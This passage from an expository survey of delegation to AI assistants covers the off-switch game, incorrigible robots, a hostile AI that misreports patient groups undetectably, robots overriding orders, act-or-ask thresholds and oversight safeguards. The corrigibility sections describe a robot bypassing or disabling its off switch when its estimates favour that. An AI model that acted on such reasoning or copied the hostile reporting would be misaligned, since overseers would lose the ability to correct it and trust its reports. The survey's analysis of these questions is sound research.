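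Under some conditions, though, asking for advice is better than granting full freedom. One is that the delegator doesn't know which way the delegate leans. If the assistant is equally likely to want six minutes too many or six too few, Ottaviani shows that advice can do as well as the best capped delegation, with a loss of 0.0087, compared with 0.010 under full freedom. Another is that the delegate chooses what to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2016), in a paper later published as *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, let an expert decide how much to learn about its own interests and how much about the decision-maker's. An expert with full control learns only about its own interests, but one that has to persuade the decision-maker learns things that matter to both, so the decision-maker is better off asking for advice.

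A more basic doubt is whether software anticipates the user's correction, as the argument against advice assumes. If the assistant is a fixed program that adds six minutes to everything, Marta can subtract six minutes and lose nothing. But developers do revise their products, and they do so for all users at once. In Ottaviani's model, when a share *p* of the audience corrects for the adviser's bias *b* and the rest follow the advice literally, the adviser exaggerates by *b*/(1 − *p*). If half of the users are wary, it adds twelve minutes instead of six. The wary users still lose nothing, while the trusting ones lose 0.04, four times as much as they would if everyone were trusting.

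### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask who controls a decision when gathering information takes effort. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what happens. A boss who has the right to overrule a subordinate but knows too little to do so sensibly approves whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

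In their model the delegator learns which option is best with probability *E*, and the delegate does so with probability *e*. Her best option is worth *B* to her, and the delegate's favorite is worth α*B*, where α measures how well their interests agree. Learning costs her *g*(*E*). Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*) if she keeps formal authority, and

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*(*E*) if she gives it away.

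If nobody's effort changed, the principal would always do better by keeping authority, because she could overrule the delegate whenever both were informed. Her gain would be *eE*(1 − α)*B*. The case for giving authority away is that a delegate that expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate.

In an invented example, each side's best option is worth 1 to it and the other side's favorite is worth 0.8. Becoming informed with probability *p* takes effort that lowers a side's payoff by 0.6*p*². If the delegator keeps authority, she is informed 62.5% of the time and the delegate 31%. The decisions are worth 0.72 to her, her effort subtracts 0.23, and she nets 0.48. If she gives authority to the delegate, the two percentages swap. The decisions are then worth 0.62 to her, but her effort subtracts only 0.06, so she nets 0.56.

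The model's argument about initiative applies poorly to software, because a program does not reduce its effort when its user overrules it. Within this model, the user therefore has no reason to give up the right to override the program and can instead use it less often.

The idea of real authority applies very well to software agents. Aghion and Tirole list conditions, including overload and urgent decisions, that shift control to subordinates even when the boss keeps every formal right. A user who gets forty approval requests in a morning is similarly overloaded. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that support managers. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if people still sign off. A log showing that a human approved every action is therefore weak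 evidence of who made the decisions.

Aghion and Tirole also describe what they call contingent delegation, an arrangement between keeping authority and giving it away. The delegate acts without approval, and the delegator can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. If Marta can cancel a booking for a fee, she will do so only when the mistake costs her more than the fee. The arrangement suits refundable purchases, but not deleting the only copy of a file.

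### Delegates whose aims are unknown

In the taxi example, Marta knows that the bias is six minutes. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that assuming a known bias is unrealistic for AI systems, and treat both the agent's values and its accuracy as uncertain. They find that being willing to hand an agent any decision at all requires near-perfect alignment of values, as well as deference to the agent's beliefs. Handing it only decisions of a particular kind can be rational even if it is considerably misaligned, provided it is accurate enough or can do things the delegator cannot. Unlike the older models, theirs also allows for a capable agent facing different problems than the delegator would. An assistant that can negotiate with sellers may get Marta better fares, but may also get her into disputes she would never have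 had on her own.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a medical designer who asks an AI which patients need a risky treatment, without knowing whether the AI is helpful or hostile. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, and treating one who doesn't is worth −1. The designer knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, and gives the AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The best and worst outcomes both occur when the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A helpful AI reports this, and the payoff is 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer cannot detect the lie, because the report matches the known total of 40%, and so treats the larger group. The payoff is then −0.6 per patient, compared with zero for treating nobody.

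Their remedy resembles a cap, but it limits the AI's information rather than its choices. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI receives just one attribute, which separates 1% of patients from the rest. The AI can then cause at most 1% of patients to be wrongly treated. Revealing less reduces the possible benefit as well as the possible harm, so how much to reveal depends on how likely the designer thinks the AI is to be hostile.

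Caps are also useful when the delegator is unsure how biased a delegate is. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that if the delegator's payoff is concave enough, roughly meaning that large mistakes hurt her disproportionately, she should set the same cap for every delegate rather than offer them different terms.

### The off-switch game

In the economists' models, the delegate has its own aims. Two models from AI research instead assume that the agent wants exactly what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. This agent is similar to the well-meaning delegate that Falcone and Castelfranchi describe. Both models are used to study when such an agent should accept correction.

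*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), models a robot considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

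Suppose the 8:05 is full and the assistant is considering the 7:35. It estimates an 80% chance that the change benefits Marta by 10 and a 20% chance that it leaves her worse off by 20. Buying at once is worth 4 on average. If the assistant waits and she always decides correctly, the average rises to 8 because she blocks the bad change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate allows *U* to be either positive or negative.

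The result weakens quickly when the human makes mistakes. If Marta gives the wrong answer a fraction *q* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12*q*, which is better than the 4 from acting only if *q* is below one-third. If the assistant is instead 98% sure that the change is good, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*q*, so an error rate of 4% is enough to make bypassing her the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

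Their general formula covers a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human permits an action worth *U*, π′ is the slope of that function, and *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's answers track the real value. The second is what overrides would cost if they were random, like a lightning strike.

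Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that reduces its usefulness, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. They also point out that in their game the human's answer is the robot's only source of information. If it had others, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide.

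### When disobedience helps, and when it backfires

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot tries to infer her preferences from the orders, and at each step it can obey or do something else. The paper defines the robot's autonomy advantage as how much more value its actions produce, on average, than the ordered actions would have. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero.

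Milli and colleagues' main theorem is that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse in expectation than an obedient one if it acts on the average of its updated beliefs about the person's preferences. The two robots behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose Marta orders a train ticket through a software assistant every week and sometimes misreads the timetable. After enough weeks, the assistant knows how she weighs price against arrival time and can tell whether an unusual order is a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the person, the robot's advantage over the obedient one grew more slowly for more error-prone people, because careless orders reveal less about what someone wants, but it eventually became larger.

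All of this depends on the model being correct. Suppose Marta often picks a slower, more expensive train because a friend takes it, but the assistant tracks only price and time. Her sensible orders look like mistakes, and the assistant overrides them. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient than a correctly specified robot and still ended up with the full advantage. It is therefore much safer for an agent to consider too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

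Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features, using a robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, which means picking the preferences that make the orders most probable. Such a robot should follow nearly any first order, because some set of preferences usually makes that order the best choice. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it could have explained each order on its own. If it often could not, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. This check improved the performance of robots with missing features, while robots with complete lists did just as well as before.

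The check catches only one kind of error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programmer's mistake in the robot's reward function removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey concludes that obedience to shutdown should depend on a weaker assumption than the correctness of the whole model, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. I think this is the strongest reply to the off-switch game, because a robot with a wrong model can be confident where it most needs correction.

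Later papers mostly specify the conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under several assumptions, an agent of this type shuts down when it should. These include that the human never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but does not show that it is sufficient. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives each side private information and penalizes both asking and overseeing. In that game, a question itself alerts Marta if the assistant asks only when something looks wrong, but gives her no information if the assistant asks every time.

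### What the models assume away

The squared loss in the taxi example treats ten minutes too many as being as bad as ten too few. That is plainly false for someone catching a train. A bias toward extra time would harm Marta much less than the table implies, and a bias toward too little time would harm her much more. The thresholds of 0.27 and 0.289 depend on this loss function and the uniform distribution, so they should not be applied to a real agent.

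Most of these models also cover a single decision and assume that the delegator can set limits and hold to them. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) relax these assumptions by modeling a delegator who faces one delegate after another. They find that letting the delegate decide freely up to a threshold is still best when biases are small. But in all these economic models, the delegate stays within its limits. A software agent does so only if something enforces them, and an instruction in plain language may not.

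None of the models separates means from goals, either. They treat picking another seller and picking another train alike, as actions with some value to Marta. They also give permission no value in itself. Milli and colleagues count it as a full success when a robot revises a person's orders without asking and she ends up better off, whereas Falcone and Castelfranchi would say that she may still have grounds to object. Finally, the models include only the delegator's losses, so an assistant that cancels a colleague's reservation to get Marta her seat would count as successful.

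## Mathematical models of when to act, ask or hand over control

A delegator can limit her assistant's choices before the work begins, but during the work the assistant must still choose, perhaps many times a day, between acting, asking her and doing nothing. The off-switch game includes a choice of this kind, but in that game asking carries no penalty and the human always answers. Other models include a penalty for interrupting the person, who may be busy, slow to reply or unreachable.

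### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on to Outlook email, read each message that its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then opened her calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derives the rule for choosing among these actions from expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

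Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal *G*, here making an appointment. The expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = *p* · *u*(act, *G*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, not *G*),

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose Marta opens an email in which a client mentions Thursday afternoon, and the outcomes have these (invented) values for her:

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
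|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant does nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Assistant asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Acting is worth *p*, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.5*p*, and asking is worth 0.8 either way, because Marta gets what she wants but has to answer a question. An assistant that couldn't ask should act whenever *p* is above two-thirds. One that can ask should do nothing below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. If Marta disliked questions more, so that asking was worth only 0.6, asking would never be the best option, because the better of the other two is always worth at least two-thirds.

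The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance on a large screen. If that raises the value of acting wrongly from 0 to 0.5, the assistant can act once *p* passes 0.6 instead of 0.8. If Marta is in a hurry and would have no time to make an appointment herself, doing nothing when she wants one might be worth 0 instead of 0.5, and the assistant should start asking when *p* reaches 0.2. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, so the threshold for acting is higher.

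If a question carries the same penalty *c* whatever the answer, and a wrong action carries a penalty *L*, the upper threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*. The assistant should act without asking only if *p* is greater than this. In the table, *c* is 0.2 and *L* is 1, so the threshold is 0.8. If the penalty for a wrong action were 20 times as large, the threshold would be 0.99.

When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it did only part of the task, opening the calendar at the most likely week and leaving the rest to the user. An assistant unsure about the 7:35 could similarly hold a seat without buying it. LookOut also delayed its offers, because users wanted to finish reading first. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the message's length, though not in proportion.

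He reports no comparison of users' results with and without the thresholds. The thresholds also depend on an accurate estimate of *p*. LookOut's initial training set contained about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that did not. Unless its designers correct for the difference, a program trained on an even split will overestimate *p* in an inbox where only one message in ten calls for a calendar, and will act when it should ask. LookOut kept learning from its user's behavior, which could gradually reduce this error.

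### When the person may not answer

If a LookOut user ignored a question, the program apologized and disappeared. An assistant that works with other people often can't drop the question, because those people may be waiting for the decision. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe took up this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after the first version of Electric Elves, a set of assistants for their research group, had handled it badly.

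Their solution is a transfer-of-control strategy, an ordered plan of who holds a decision and for how long. In their notation, *H*(5)*A* means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides by itself. The plan can also include changes of coordination, written *D*, which buy time. Postponing a meeting by 15 minutes is one example. The value of a strategy is

EU = ∫ *P*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

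where *P*(*t*) is the probability density that whoever holds the decision makes it at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of that decision, and *W*(*t*) is the cost to the team of having waited until then. A change of coordination has a cost of its own, but moves *W* back to an earlier and cheaper point.

A single hand-over can fail. Suppose, for example, that Marta's colleagues in Rome are waiting for her at one o'clock, and someone has to decide whether they should start without her. Marta's decision is worth 10 to the group and the assistant's guess is worth 2. The first ten minutes of waiting lose the group 1, and each further ten minutes lose it twice as much as the ten before. After an hour the meeting is lost and the total loss stops rising. Marta has an 80% chance of answering in any ten minutes if she is at a computer, and a 30% chance if she is on a train with poor reception.

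| Strategy | At a computer | On the train |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant decides at once | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ask Marta and wait as long as it takes | 8.3 | −6.3 |
| Ask, then decide after 20 minutes | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Ask, postpone after 20 minutes, ask again, then decide after 20 more | 8.5 | 4.0 |

Waiting for Marta works well when she is at a computer but is by far the worst strategy when she is on the train, even though she makes the better decision in both cases. On the train, the loss from each ten minutes of delay is twice the previous one, while the chance that she still hasn't answered falls by only 30%, so the expected loss from each successive wait is 1.4 times the last. After 20 minutes, waiting another ten would lose 4 units of value for a 30% chance of a decision that is 8 units better, an expected gain of only 2.4, so the assistant should take the decision back.

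The last row assumes that postponing the meeting costs 1 and returns the cost of waiting to its starting level. One postponement is then worthwhile, but if a second cost 2 because the colleagues were by then annoyed, the assistant would do better to decide. Scerri and colleagues prove that any number of postponements can be the best, depending on the costs, response times and decision quality.

They also show that an agent should not always take control back. If the harm from waiting grows at a constant rate, and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, the reasons for waiting don't change as time passes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

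Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of four strategies for meetings like their own, assuming that users took five minutes on average to answer in the office and an hour on a handheld device.

| Meeting and user's location | Agent decides | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
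| Small meeting, active participant, away | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

A missed reply could not realistically do 10¹⁷ units of harm to a research group. Those figures come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which cannot hold for long. The other, more informative columns show that asking and then deciding is never worse than deciding alone, but it is no better when the user is away and the meeting is a large one they would attend passively. Postponing helps in only one of the four cases, and only slightly.

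### Computing a strategy

Comparing every possible strategy by hand soon becomes impractical, so Scerri and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action taken. A situation includes who holds the decision, whether anyone has answered, the time, and facts such as where the user is. In each situation, the agent can hand the decision to someone, wait, or change the coordination. A standard algorithm computes the value of each situation from the values of those that could follow it, in effect working backward from the deadline.

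The result is a policy, which is a table giving the best action for every situation. The policy for a single meeting covered 2,800 situations. The agent can therefore change its sequence of actions as the situation changes. If Marta gets off the train and sits down at a computer, her chance of answering rises and a different entry applies. Because the calculation accounts for later steps, it also favors one long postponement over several short ones.

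Users could forbid actions or situations, and some ruled out moving meetings to lunchtime. If a user's rules excluded every action in some situation, the agent also had to avoid any action that might lead to that situation. These rules let users restrict an agent without understanding its probabilities.

When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalties for rescheduling a meeting and for keeping colleagues waiting, they found that the agent asked in the most situations when the penalties were intermediate. If the penalty for rescheduling is tiny, the agent's mistakes do little harm and it may as well decide. If the penalty is extremely high, the agent can be confident that it shouldn't reschedule, so it doesn't need to ask. When the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was very high, the agent decided alone because it couldn't risk a slow reply, even though its decisions were poor. High stakes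 therefore favor asking if the harm comes from a wrong decision, but acting alone if it comes from a late one.

In 70% of randomly generated cases with three to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, the agent gave that party a brief chance to decide and then decided itself. Longer plans were useful mainly when the harm from waiting was moderate. These cases were generated from the model itself, and the meeting model assumes that any answer from the user is correct. If users make mistakes, asking them is less useful, as the off-switch game showed.

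### Several agents and one busy person

A person who runs several agents at once can become a bottleneck. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a group of agents, each lacking one piece of information it needs to finish its task. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and can also ask the person they all share. She is available in each period with probability *a*, and then answers at most one question. The model assigns a penalty to every period of delay, every search, every question and every answer.

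Suppose one of Marta's agents needs to know the longest delivery time she would accept for an order. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ].

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.15/0.70, or 0.21. If that also fails, the third succeeds with probability 0.075/0.55, or 0.14. The probability falls even though each search is equally thorough, because every failure makes it less likely that the answer is there to find.

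An agent with nothing else to do should therefore search until it has failed some number of times, then ask the person. That number depends heavily on the cost of interrupting her. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, with the same *p* and α, the person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and each period of delay costs 1, as does an answer. The agent should ask at once if submitting a question costs up to 1.5, after three failures if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. After asking, it should keep searching while she is away and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

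One might expect an agent with other work to do to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose that one search settles whether the records hold the answer, the chance that they do is 50%, she is still available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and everything else costs 1. The expected total costs are then:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
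| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search before it asks, because searching fills time it would otherwise waste. If it has other work, searching delays that work, but the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. It should then ask first, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. This result depends on the agent's option to withdraw the question. If the agent had to stop searching once it had asked, it should search first even with other work left. A low number of questions is therefore not good evidence that an agent uses its delegator's attention well.

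The person also cannot rank the waiting questions by urgency alone, or by any other score calculated for each task separately. In Wang and colleagues' example, task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B is less urgent, and its search has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10 against 6.14. If there is also a task C that only she can settle, she should answer B first, for 7.36 against 7.65. A and B are unchanged, but while she answers B, A's search will probably succeed and leave her free for C. If she answered A first, B and C would probably both end up waiting for her.

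Computing an exact solution becomes unmanageable as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy exactly solves each task alone and each pair of tasks, and treats the extra loss when a pair shares one person as a penalty for using her attention. For example, suppose two stalled tasks lose 4 and 1 per period of delay and she is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty is 2.

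In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and at worst 1.87%. On average, its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. However, a policy that weighed searching against asking for each task separately, ignoring the queue, was only 1.24% above the optimum on average. In small groups, therefore, most of the reduction comes from deciding sensibly between searching and asking. Coordination reduced cost by a further 2% with four tasks and 12% with 48, so it matters more as the group grows.

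Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks under these policies. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, coordination saved 11% on average, but with a standard deviation of 27% across only ten groups of tasks. A script that always gave the right answer stood in for the person. The policy, not the language model, determined when to ask, so the experiment did not test whether language models ask when they should. Pochampally tests this directly.

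The model's biggest omission is that the agent never acts on a guess, whereas in Scerri and colleagues' model it does so when nobody answers. Wang and colleagues suggest adding guesses that may have to be redone. The policy also needs an estimate of how often the person is available. When the researchers set this estimate 0.2 too low, the average loss was under 1%, but in the worst case the result was 10% worse than the optimum.

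### Delegation envelopes

Like the models of discretion, these calculations leave out whether the delegator has allowed an action. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, treat permission separately by defining a delegation envelope, the set of actions that a delegator has authorized in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must stop outside it or pass the matter to someone with the authority to decide.

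An action is inside the envelope if it fits the meaning of the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method, and falls within the agent's authority. Armesto and Kolb's example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it can hold a fare and draft a notice. It should ask about an increase close to the limit, and must not change an international itinerary without approval. It must also use the current travel policy, because even a cheap flight fails the evidence condition if the agent chose it using an outdated policy.

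Often the agent can't be sure that the conditions hold. An action *x* then belongs to the envelope only if

Pr(all four conditions hold for *x*) ≥ α(*R*(*x*)),

where *R*(*x*) measures how severe the action is and the threshold α (unrelated to the search probability above) never falls as severity rises. Suppose the assistant is 97% sure of each condition and the four are independent. It is then 89% sure of all of them, which might be enough to hold a seat but not to buy a nonrefundable ticket.

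Armesto and Kolb don't say how high the threshold should be, but the rule derived from Horvitz's approach gives a possible value for each action. If a question takes attention that Marta values at two euros, a mistaken hold costs her 10 euros and a mistaken purchase costs her 200, then 1 − *c*/*L* gives thresholds of 80% for holding the seat and 99% for buying it. At 89%, the assistant should hold the seat and ask before buying. However, Horvitz's probability is the chance that the user wants the action, while Armesto and Kolb's is the chance that she has authorized it.

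The definition sorts actions into only two groups, inside and outside, but the agent is supposed to behave in three ways: act, ask or escalate. Armesto and Kolb's sample specification has the same gap. The agent may act up to $200 and must escalate above that, so there is no range in which it asks. A workable version needs two thresholds, as LookOut had.

Armesto and Kolb also add a condition on the whole sequence of actions, because actions that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. The condition covers matters such as order, accumulated risk and the separation of duties. For example, an organization may let an employee draft and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both for the same payment. Likewise, six rebookings could each stay under the $200 limit and together cost almost $1,200.

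They report no empirical evaluation but propose one in which researchers would change a single condition of a task, for example by replacing the travel policy with an old version, and check whether the agent detected the change. Researchers would have to measure two error rates together, since an agent that escalates everything never acts without authority but is useless. The closest thing to a field trial is the bans that users could impose in Scerri and colleagues' system, which constrained real agents but did not involve evidence rules or severity thresholds. Software for checking permissions is also in ordinary use. Whether combining the four conditions prevents enough failures to justify the extra work remains untested.

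### Adjusting authority during the work

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for when to change an envelope, which otherwise stays fixed. Under these rules, a delegator monitors the work and reconsiders the arrangement if the task changes, a resource becomes unavailable, a security system raises an alarm, or the delegate slows down, overspends, fails a check or stops responding. Her response can range from changing a setting to dividing up the task again and giving the parts to other agents.

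The agent's response depends mainly on whether the action can be undone. If a seller's program stops responding before Marta has paid, her assistant can try another seller. If something goes wrong partway through an irreversible and important step, the framework requires the agent to stop at once or call a human. In Scerri and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent takes control back whenever waiting becomes too harmful. If nobody answers, it may make an irreversible decision, provided that the expected harm from a mistake is low enough.

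Tomašev and colleagues would also base a delegate's authority on its record. Agents that had earned little trust would face spending limits and mandatory supervision, while those with a good reputation would work with little intervention. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, it would receive access only when needed and only until the task ended. A "circuit breaker" would immediately cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation dropped suddenly or its behavior looked suspicious.

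Long chains of delegation need a further rule, because Marta can't inspect every program that her assistant's seller relies on. Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, set points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Because too many requests would lead people to approve them without reading, they suggest letting low-risk work proceed and demanding more attention when uncertainty is high. Wang and colleagues' penalty for using the human's attention is one way to make that precise, although their model doesn't include careless approvals.

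Some of these safeguards could create new problems. A delegator that reacts to every dip in performance may pass a task back and forth between two mediocre agents, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and fees for frequent changes. An agent could also build a reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They report no experiments with the framework, so it is unknown how well these remedies work or how sensitive a circuit breaker should be.

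In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) describes a problem he calls masking, in which an accurate record misleads a delegator about an agent's competence because someone corrected the agent's work before it was scored. In his example, the agent gets two-thirds of its work right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of the delivered work is correct. If the delegator takes 90% as the agent's own accuracy and removes the reviewer, accuracy falls to 67%. This result follows from arithmetic, but Azevedo supports his wider theory only with simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow. A delegator who uses an agent's record to decide whether to give it more freedom should score its work before anyone corrects it.

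## A simulated hospital in which assistants may change the goal

Unlike the mathematical models, *How Autonomy and Trust Influence Patient Satisfaction Under Dynamic Dependencies* separates the freedom to choose how to reach a goal from the freedom to change the goal. Stella, Sapienza and Falcone simulate a children's hospital in which every patient has a software assistant. They compare assistants with zero, realization and meta-level autonomy. The design draws on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of trust.

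The same three researchers presented an earlier simulation, *The Roles of Autonomy and Trust in Hybrid Societies*, at the DISCOLI (2025) workshop in Lucca. They found that autonomy could leave more goals unmet when potential partners readily accepted work they lacked the competence to do. The 2026 study examines more closely when this happens and what patients gain in return.

### The hospital and its assistants

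The hospital has either 24 or 60 patients, each with one assistant. At each step of simulated time, a patient has a 10% chance of needing treatment, which takes the assistant eight steps to give. The patient then asks for a reward. Stella and colleagues leave the rewards abstract and call them resources, but they could be puzzles, comics or snacks. Each assistant can fetch one resource itself, and other assistants hold the rest.

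Suppose a patient called Luca asks for a puzzle. With zero autonomy, his assistant has to manage alone. With realization autonomy, it may ask another assistant that can fetch puzzles to get one. With meta-level autonomy, it may do that or bring Luca a comic.

The assistants also differ in competence and willingness. A careful assistant delivers a resource undamaged 95% of the time, and a careless one only 5%. A fast assistant takes five steps to make a delivery, and a slow one takes 15. An unwilling assistant refuses new requests while it is working on one, whereas a willing assistant queues up to two more. All assistants give priority to their own patients.

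Luca gives each resource a value between 0.05 and 0.95. A health condition and an ethical value rule out some resources for him, and the assistant must always respect both. His explicit goal is whatever he asks for. His implicit goal is a more general preference that either of two particular resources would satisfy, and at first he doesn't know he has it.

This resembles Marta's discovery that she likes the quiet carriage. Her need to be in Rome by one o'clock is different, because she knew about it but didn't mention it. The simulation also has no equivalent of the track works, where carrying out the request exactly would defeat its purpose. It can therefore show how well assistants discover tastes that delegators didn't know they had, but not how well they protect a delegator from a request that no longer makes sense.

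In the main experiment, all the assistants in a run have the same autonomy, care, speed and willingness. Stella and colleagues ran each of the 24 combinations 30 times at each hospital size, for 50,000 steps per run. In a second experiment, they gave the assistants random mixtures of care, speed and willingness and varied only the level of autonomy.

### Two measures of satisfaction

The explicit score starts from the value of what the patient receives, which is halved if the resource arrives damaged. If Luca asks for resource *R* and receives a different one, *R*′, the score also depends on how surprising that is:

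surprise = min(2, −log₆ P(receive *R*′ | request *R*)).

If one in six of Luca's requests for a puzzle brings him a comic, the surprise is 1. If one in 36 or fewer do, it is 2, the maximum. If all of them do, it is zero.

The model multiplies surprise by the difference in value between the two resources and by a weight that depends on the patient's temperament, then subtracts the result from the substitute's value. Suppose the puzzle is worth 0.8 to Luca, the comic that replaces it is worth 0.5, and the surprise is 1. If he dislikes changes, the weight is 0.7 and the comic scores 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.29. If he tolerates them, the weight is 0.3 and the comic scores 0.41.

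Finally, the model multiplies the result by the patient's remaining patience after *t* steps of waiting:

patience = 1 − *t*²/30².

The patient runs out of patience after 30 steps. If he has to wait longer, he cancels the request and the explicit score is −2. A typical successful delivery scores well under 1, so one cancellation can outweigh several successes.

The implicit score is 1 if the resource meets the implicit goal and arrives intact, or 0.5 if it meets the goal but arrives damaged. If the assistant brings nothing, or brings something else that misses the implicit goal, the score is the value of the requested resource minus 1, which is normally negative. Each time a resource meets the implicit goal, its value to the patient rises by 0.1 to represent growing awareness of the goal. Patience does not affect this score unless the patient cancels.

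Stella and colleagues compare averages over the last 200 samples of each run, by which time patients and assistants have had a long time to adapt to each other.

### Learning by trial and error

The assistants learn when to delegate or change a request instead of following a built-in rule. They use an algorithm called *n*-step SARSA (short for "state, action, reward, state, action"). Each assistant keeps a table that estimates how well each possible action works in each situation. After taking an action, it adds up the rewards from the next *n* steps, giving later rewards less weight, and adds its current estimate of how well things will go from there. It then moves the old estimate for that action part of the way toward this total.

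For example, suppose an assistant's estimate for asking a certain partner is 0.2, the total after asking is 1.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.2), or 0.3. An assistant chooses at random at first, and later usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

The reward at the end of each request is

reward = explicit satisfaction + 2 × implicit satisfaction.

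Stella and colleagues describe this doubling as a neutral way to balance the two scores. It has some justification, since explicit scores can fall to −2 while implicit scores stay between −1 and 1. But it is also a choice about what the assistants should prioritize, and it affects how to interpret the results.

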